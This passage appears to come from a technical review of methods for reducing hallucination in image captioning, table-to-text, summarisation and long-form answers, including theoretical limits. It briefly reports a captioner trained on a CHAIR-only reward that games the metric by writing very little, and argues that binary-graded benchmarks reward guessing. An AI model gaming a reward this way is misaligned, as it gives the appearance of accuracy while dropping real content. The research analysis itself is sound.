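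Their check of CHAIR matters more for the other methods. They inspected LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 MSCOCO images and judged that more than 55 percent of the hallucinations CHAIR reported were not errors. Some came from misreading the caption, such as counting "passenger seats" as a passenger. Others were real objects that the human captions had omitted, such as a laptop's keyboard. Wang and Lai found few misreadings in the same model's captions, so missing labels probably explain much of the difference.

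If the 55 percent figure is roughly right, a classifier trained on CHAIR's labels learns to treat some real details as invented. Its improvement in CHAIR could then come partly from omitting real details that annotators rarely mention. The Open Images test guards against this because it counts only objects people confirmed were absent.

### Rewarding accuracy and coverage in training

Training can also teach a model to avoid invented objects without changing the decoder. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward that depended only on CHAIR with one that used each caption's F1 score, which also rewards recall. A penalty kept the model's word probabilities close to their original values so that captions did not turn into lists of objects.

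They left all of InstructBLIP's own weights unchanged and trained only a *soft prompt*, a set of 20 learned inputs placed before the instruction.

| Version of InstructBLIP | CHAIRi (%) | CHAIRs (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.8 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| Handwritten cautious prompts | 20.9 | 45.1 | 63.1 |
| Trained on CHAIR alone | 6.3 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
| Trained on F1 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 70.2 |

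The two rewards led to almost the same CHAIRi, but the model trained on CHAIR alone named less than a third as many of the real objects as the model trained with the F1 reward. It had learned to score well by generating very little text. With the F1 reward, recall fell by only 1.1 points while average length fell from 110 to 81 tokens, so most of the omitted text was not about real objects from the MSCOCO categories.

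Recall fell so little that early stopping can't explain much of the gain, which makes the result good evidence of a better trade-off on MSCOCO. The gain can't come from better vision, because the image encoder did not change. The soft prompt evidently led the model to make better use of the visual information it already had.

The benefit was smaller on Visual Genome, which labels many more kinds of object. There, a hallucination measure similar to CHAIRi fell from 22.3 to 15.6 percent, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report coverage. On MSCOCO, the reward used the same 80 categories as the test. When object detectors supplied the labels instead, CHAIRi was still only 7.8 percent, but those detectors were also trained on the MSCOCO categories. Each result comes from a single training run.

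### Longer captions from Qwen3-VL

InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, hallucinates unusually often, so results from it are weak evidence of how much newer models can improve. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with a method called PAGER.

They first used a language model to split detailed human descriptions into single claims. A sentence in a generated caption is *supported* if it matches a claim, *contradicted* if it conflicts with a claim and matches none, and *generic* if it does neither. Generic sentences can be vague filler or true details that the human description omits.

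In six captioning models, contradicted text was most common in the middle half of the caption, where the models added finer details. Generic text rose sharply in the last quarter, which fits Peng and colleagues' finding that models name few objects of any kind at the very end.

PAGER rewards supported claims, with an extra reward for supported details in the middle of a caption. It penalises contradicted claims, generic closing sentences and excessive length. During training, the model writes eight captions for each image and learns to make those with above-average rewards more probable.

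| Part of the caption | Supported, before → after (%) | Contradicted, before → after (%) | Generic, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53.1 → 53.0 | 32.6 → 31.8 | 14.3 → 15.2 |
| Last quarter | 29.0 → 43.6 | 29.8 → 23.5 | 41.2 → 32.9 |

The opening hardly changed, but the ending improved in all three respects. In the middle half, the contradicted share fell from about 42 to 35 percent. Volunteers compared 150 contradicted sentences from the six models with the images and confirmed a conflict in 93 percent of cases.

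The captions became much longer, so these percentages do not show that there were fewer errors per caption. Average length rose from 257 to 412 tokens on one set of images and from 229 to 423 on another. Unless the sentences also became much longer, the number of contradicted sentences per caption probably rose even though their share fell.

The extra text added less detail than its length suggests. Multiplying average length by the reported number of facts per 100 tokens gives about 14 facts per caption before and after training on the first set, and an increase from about 12 to 14 on the second. An F1 measure of factual accuracy and completeness rose from 50.7 to 52.6 on the first set and from 48.2 to 50.2 on the second. Qwen3-VL can therefore improve both accuracy and completeness, but the overall gain is modest and comes with much longer captions.

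Another version of the reward shows that encouraging the model to add detail instead of generic text can still make it invent more. When Hu and colleagues simply rewarded claims more the later they came, generic text in the last quarter fell slightly further, to 30.7 percent, but contradicted text there was 29.1 percent, against 23.5 percent with PAGER.

### Computing cost

| Method | One-time training | Cost of each caption |
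|---|---|---|
| Reward-guided, 10 candidates | 9 minutes on 8 H100 processors | 6.8 seconds, against 1.4 for greedy decoding |
| Reward-guided, 30 candidates | the same | 14.8 seconds, against 1.4 |
| Verifier-guided, mild | a logistic regression on about 4,000 mentions | 2.7 seconds, against 1.7 |
| Differentiated beam decoding | none | not reported, but needs a parallel search and a second pass |
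| Training on F1 | about a day on 8 A6000 processors | almost no extra time per token |
| PAGER | about two days on 32 A100 processors | 60 to 85 percent more tokens |

The times come from different hardware and captions of different lengths, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The verifier's figure is for short NoCaps captions, 85 percent of which needed no correction. A paragraph-length caption names more objects and would probably need more correction.

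Reward-guided decoding generates about 30 times as much text as greedy decoding but takes about 11 times as long, because it processes the candidates together. Using ten candidates instead of 30 still achieves 88 percent of the reduction in CHAIRi. Checking every sentence also saves work. Mañas and colleagues found fewer hallucinations when the decoder chose from five candidates for each sentence than when it chose from 30 complete captions.

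For a service that writes millions of captions, a day or two of training may take less compute than extra decoding work on every request. A developer who wants to adjust the balance for each user would need a decoder with a variable weight or threshold, because the trained models have a fixed balance. Of the two adjustable methods, the verifier takes less compute, but it needs access to the model's attention and a new classifier for each model. Mañas and colleagues, by contrast, used the same reward models with LLaVA-1.5, Llama-3.2-Vision and SmolVLM-2 without retraining the reward models.

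## Does the same trade-off appear outside image captioning?

Models that turn a table into a sentence, summarise an article or answer a question from memory also add false details. Making them favour confident statements tends to remove true details as well as false ones. How many true details they lose depends on the task and on what the confidence measure is based on.

### Sentences written from tables

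The closest comparison with captioning comes from Xiao and Wang, who also tested their penalised beam search on ToTTo, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia tables with single sentences. Annotators highlighted the cells that support each sentence, and the model has to write a sentence from those cells and the page's titles. As in captioning, the decoder penalised disagreement between five trained models.

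To compare the output with human sentences, they used BLEU. It finds the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for lengths from one to four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If the outputs are shorter overall than the references, BLEU also multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

brevity penalty = e^(1 − r/c), where r is the total length of the references and c is the total length of the outputs

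Outputs with 80 percent as many words as the references therefore keep 78 percent of their score. Like CIDEr, BLEU does not use the source, so people also rated 100 outputs at each penalty weight λ.

| λ | Faithful to the table (%) | Fluent (%) | BLEU | Covers less than the reference (%) | Covers more than the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 92 | 40.1 | 34 | 6 |
| 10 | 84 | 83 | 33.6 | 41 | 8 |
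| 20 | 80 | 73 | 27.4 | 52 | 6 |

At a λ of 10, faithfulness rose by 5 points, while BLEU fell by 6.5 and fluency by 9. At 20, almost all of the gain in faithfulness was gone, BLEU and fluency had fallen further, and more than half of the sentences covered less than the reference. With only 100 outputs per setting, each faithfulness figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the rise and fall in faithfulness could both be due to chance, but the overall loss of fluency is too large to be.

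In captioning, the hallucination rate kept falling up to the strongest penalty. The contrast with ToTTo may be partly due to the different measures. CHAIR checks only objects, so a garbled caption can still get a perfect score, whereas the ToTTo raters judged whole sentences.

In one published example, raising λ from 10 to 20 removed a correct fact. At 10, the model wrote "in virgin islands at the 2008 summer olympics, barrows received 164 points". At 20, it wrote "thomas barrows received a total score of 164", omitting both the Olympics and the Virgin Islands. The penalty helped in another example. Without it, the model wrote that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award for "his performance in janet gaynor", and a λ of 10 removed that phrase.

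Xiao and Wang also ranked ordinary outputs by their average uncertainty. Among the least uncertain 5 percent, 99 percent were faithful, compared with 79 percent in the middle and 41 percent among the most uncertain. This relationship is much stronger than the small effect of the penalty would suggest. But the ranking compares sentences about different tables, and some tables are easier to describe. A decoder chooses between sentences about the same table, where confidence may be less informative. Petryk and colleagues found a similar difference in captioning, where confidence was more useful for choosing between images than between captions of the same image.

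The ranking may also explain why caution reduces detail. Sentences of medium uncertainty covered more than the reference in 16.9 percent of cases, against 7.7 percent for the least uncertain ones. Xiao and Wang suggest that the model is less certain about facts that are true but that human writers include only some of the time.

### Confidence that depends on the table

In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) based confidence on whether a word came from the input table. They used WikiBio, which pairs the infobox, a table of facts, from each of 728,321 Wikipedia biographies with the biography's opening sentence. In 62 percent of the examples, the sentence does not match the table, so a model trained on them can learn to add facts that the table does not support.

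One box contained Frank Lino's date and place of birth and a picture captioned "FBI surveillance photo". An ordinary model called him "an American criminal defense attorney", but he was a member of a crime family. With confident decoding, the sentence ended at "is an American", which is correct but leaves out what he was known for.

The method gives each word this score:

confidence = A + (1 − A) × P

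A measures how strongly the word depends on the table, and P is its probability under a separate language model that learns common sentence patterns. Suppose "born" and "attorney" both have an A of 0.3. If P is 0.9 for "born" and 0.01 for "attorney", their confidence scores are 0.93 and 0.31. "Born" needs no support from the table because it is part of a common sentence pattern, but a profession such as "attorney" needs that support.

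Tian and colleagues used this score in training, so that the model learned mainly from the supported parts of the human sentences. They used it again in decoding to favour confident words. Some versions also replaced words below a confidence threshold with a blank and deleted the blanks at the end. People rated 500 sentences from each model.

| Model | BLEU | Faithful (%) | Table coverage (%) | Fluent (%) | Average length (words) |
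|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 41.1 | 79.6 | 39.4 | 93.6 | 19.1 |
| With confident decoding | 38.1 | 86.8 | 37.8 | 94.6 | 17.0 |
| BERT-to-LSTM | 42.5 | 75.6 | 38.4 | 95.2 | 20.1 |
| With confident decoding, threshold 0.5 | 41.7 | 79.4 | 38.7 | 97.0 | 19.3 |
| With confident decoding, threshold 0.8 | 40.2 | 84.8 | 38.7 | 89.6 | 18.7 |
| Threshold 0.8 and a bonus for length | 44.2 | 80.8 | 40.2 | 85.4 | 21.4 |

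Pointer-Generator became more faithful but wrote shorter sentences with slightly lower coverage. BERT-to-LSTM became more faithful without losing coverage, but at a threshold of 0.8 it lost fluency, probably because deleting words can break a sentence. With the length bonus, the model improved on faithfulness, coverage and BLEU, but the share of fluent sentences fell by almost 10 points.

Tian and colleagues also tried replacing their confidence score with the word's ordinary probability, and measured the result with PARENT, which compares a sentence with both the table and the human reference. Precision fell from 79.5 to 78.8 percent, but recall rose from 40.6 to 41.6 percent and F1 from 51.4 to 52.1. Their confidence score therefore traded some recall for precision without improving the overall balance.

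BLEU was a poor measure of faithfulness here, as CIDEr is in captioning. An older model, Structure-Aware Seq2Seq, had a BLEU score of 45.4, higher than that of any model in the table, but only 66.4 percent of its sentences were faithful.

### Summaries of news articles

A summariser can also fall back on common phrases that the article does not support. To counter this, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, compared each word's probability with and without the article. When the model's entropy is above a threshold, their decoder uses this score:

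score = log p(word | article, summary so far) − λ × log p(word | summary so far)

Here λ sets the strength of the subtraction. At other steps, the decoder uses the ordinary log probability. The subtraction resembles visual contrastive decoding, but the second prediction comes from a separate language model that is not given the article.

The method was tested on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. ROUGE-L measures word overlap between the generated summary and the human one, while FACTScore and FactCC use trained classifiers to estimate how much of the generated summary is supported by the article. Higher scores are better on all three.

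| Model | Decoding | ROUGE-L | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | Beam search | 0.252 | 0.155 | 0.221 |
| Small Transformer | Mutual information | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| BART | Beam search | 0.372 | 0.126 | 0.232 |
| BART | Mutual information | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.227 |

Quality hardly changed, and the method improved factuality as measured by FACTScore but not by FactCC. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its classifier was trained on XSUM, while FactCC's was trained on a different news collection. Even on FACTScore, the gain for BART, the stronger model, is tiny.

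Applying the subtraction only at uncertain steps lowered ROUGE-L by 1.0 percent, compared with 3.1 percent when it was applied at every step. Entropy was higher at the first word of a hallucination than at faithful words (3.12 versus 2.39 for BART). But in BART, the subtraction lowered the scores of hallucinated and faithful words by the same average amount, 0.07. Only the first words of hallucinations lost more, at 0.13, so the decoder had little basis for telling hallucinated words from faithful ones.

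*Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a word's probability with how common it is in texts on the same topic, and reports more faithful summaries on XSUM. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a more general version, context-aware decoding, which contrasts predictions made with and without the supplied context.

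### Precision and recall of facts

A language model that answers from memory has no table or article to copy from. Researchers score a long answer by splitting it into single claims and checking each one against outside evidence. *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines *factual precision* as how far the evidence supports the answer's claims, and *factual recall* as how far the answer covers the facts relevant to the question.

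Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of relevant facts. *Beyond Precision* builds a list from documents retrieved for each question. VeriScore, a common automatic measure, simply sets an expected number of correct claims, K, for each type of question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use it in this form:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

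recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

The final score is the F1 of precision and recall. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 30 claims, of which 18 are supported, has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.72. A cautious answer with 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 0.45, so its F1 is 0.60. A refusal scores zero. This form of recall counts supported claims without checking whether they are the important ones.

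### Models that state only confident facts

Luo and colleagues compared refusing to answer with leaving out individual claims. To teach a model to be selective, they checked the claims in each step of its reasoning against search results and labelled each step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers to use only the reliable steps. The model learned from these examples to label its own reasoning and leave out doubtful material. The table gives the average F1 on five benchmarks.

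| Model | Unchanged | Taught to refuse | Taught to select claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Refusal lowered the score sharply because it discards everything the model could have answered correctly. Selecting claims raised the score for every model, even though the answers from the three Qwen3 models became 56 to 63 percent shorter. However, the score may not reflect all the lost detail, because removing correct claims does not lower it as long as K supported claims remain.

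In another experiment, only asking the model for confident facts did not work. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, asked the open model Mistral-7B to write biographies of 183 people and include only information it was, for example, 90 percent confident in. They counted how many biographies reached the requested share of correct facts.

| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
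|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The difference between 5.5 and 3.8 percent is 10 biographies against 7, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. To train the model, Gong and colleagues took its own answers and deleted the facts it was least confident in until the rest met the target. The trained model responded to the instruction. It also gave more facts at a similar level of accuracy, although Gong and colleagues call the gap small. Even at the strictest setting, three-quarters of its biographies contained an error.

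*Truth in Contrast* (2026) shows that two gains in precision can be quite different. Its table gives the average number of claims in biographies before and after training a model on facts about one topic, and includes two training objectives, "Full" and "CFE".

| Language and training | Precision (%) | Claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, before training | 41.3 | 12.74 | 5.26 |
| English, CFE on chemical elements | 45.0 | 11.56 | 5.20 |
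| Hindi, before training | 27.5 | 11.72 | 3.22 |
| Hindi, Full on cities | 33.7 | 3.38 | 1.14 |
| Hindi, CFE on animals | 37.0 | 13.12 | 4.86 |

In English, CFE removed a net 1.18 claims per biography, about 95 percent of them false. In Hindi, Full on cities removed 8.34 claims, of which 75 percent were false. This was barely more selective than deleting claims at random, since 72.5 percent of the original Hindi claims were false. CFE on animals raised both precision and the number of correct claims. The chosen rows show the range of outcomes rather than the typical outcome.

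### The conflict between hallucination and breadth

Theorists have asked whether some of this trade-off is unavoidable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a generator that receives examples of valid strings and has to produce new ones. The valid strings form an unknown infinite set from a known, possibly infinite list of candidate sets.

They define two goals for a generator. It is *consistent* if, as the number of examples grows, the chance that it can produce any invalid or already seen string falls to zero. It has *breadth* if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string rises to one.

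A small invented example shows why the goals conflict. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or all but one are. The generator receives only valid examples. If 57 has not yet appeared, the examples so far don't show whether it is invalid or will appear later.

One strategy is for the generator to withhold the smallest number it has not yet seen. If 57 is the invalid number, the generator will eventually withhold only 57 and make no more errors. But if every number is valid, it will always be withholding a valid one. A generator that withholds nothing has full breadth, but it will always wrongly include 57 if 57 is invalid.

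Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. For most interesting collections of candidate sets, no method can eventually identify the true set from valid examples alone. In those cases, no generator in a broad class, which includes every generator that writes one token at a time, can achieve both consistency and breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that consistency without breadth is always possible for a list of candidates.

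The result depends on the generator seeing no invalid examples. If it also receives strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve both goals for any such list. In the example, the generator could offer every number until it learned that 57 was wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that feedback after initial training can reduce hallucination without narrowing what a model can produce.

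The theorem does not fix how much coverage a generator must give up for accuracy. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei can cover at least half of the valid strings while making only a finite number of errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the generator may not repeat the examples, and these can make up the other half.

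Panigrahi and colleagues then allowed errors to continue indefinitely at a limited rate. For collections too large to enumerate in any list, they found cases where some errors are necessary but allowing more than the minimum adds no breadth. Accepting more hallucination therefore does not always increase coverage, even in theory.

### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare generating a valid answer with judging whether an answer is valid. They suppose that the training text contains no errors, then consider a yes-or-no test made up half of valid answers and half of random wrong ones. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, with an answer counting as valid if its probability is high enough. They prove that

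error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The ratio divides the largest number of valid answers to any question by the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration. A birthday question has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of the test answers and δ is zero, it must give a wrong answer at least 19.5 percent of the time.

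Birthdays are hard to predict because no pattern connects a person's name to the date. Kalai and colleagues show that for such arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This share indicates how many other facts never appeared. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong.

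A program can avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it then has a large δ and is useless as a model of language. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, but later training can change it.

They blame current tests for the guessing that survives this later training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With a target of 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent. The threshold model of captioning gives the same rule when the benefit is 1 and the cost is 9.

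An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no prompts. It also defined truth more narrowly, counting a statement as a fact only if it belonged to the distribution of training documents (*Innovation*, 2026). A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

### Captioners that can check the image

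The theorem by Kalai and colleagues allows for prompts, and a prompt can include an image. The test is then to judge whether a caption is true of the picture. If one false detail makes the whole caption an error, the error rate resembles CHAIRs extended to every kind of statement.

The birthday result does not apply to plainly visible objects, because the image shows whether, for example, a man is holding an umbrella. If the model can use that evidence to separate true captions from false ones, the lower limit on its errors can be close to zero. Blurred objects and the contents of a closed bag are more like unknown birthdays. A weak image encoder also raises the limit, because it makes true and false captions harder to tell apart.

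The limit also applies to the model's own probabilities, which sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces. Greedy decoding and uncertainty penalties change how often each caption appears, so they can produce fewer errors than the original model's limit. The theorem does not predict how many real objects these methods would leave out.

Breadth, as Kalavasis and colleagues define it, also differs from recall because it concerns everything a generator could produce, not how much one caption contains. A captioner that names two of a picture's five objects at random has a recall of 40 percent, but it might still be able to produce every valid two-object caption. A greedy captioner produces only one caption per image, so it lacks this kind of breadth even if that caption names all five objects.

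The impossibility result also assumes that the generator learns only from valid examples. Captioning researchers also have labels for absent objects and pairs of better and worse captions, and they can use the image itself to show that a new caption is false. The result therefore does not rule out a captioner that names more real objects and invents fewer, but it does not show how much labelled data or how good an image encoder that would take.
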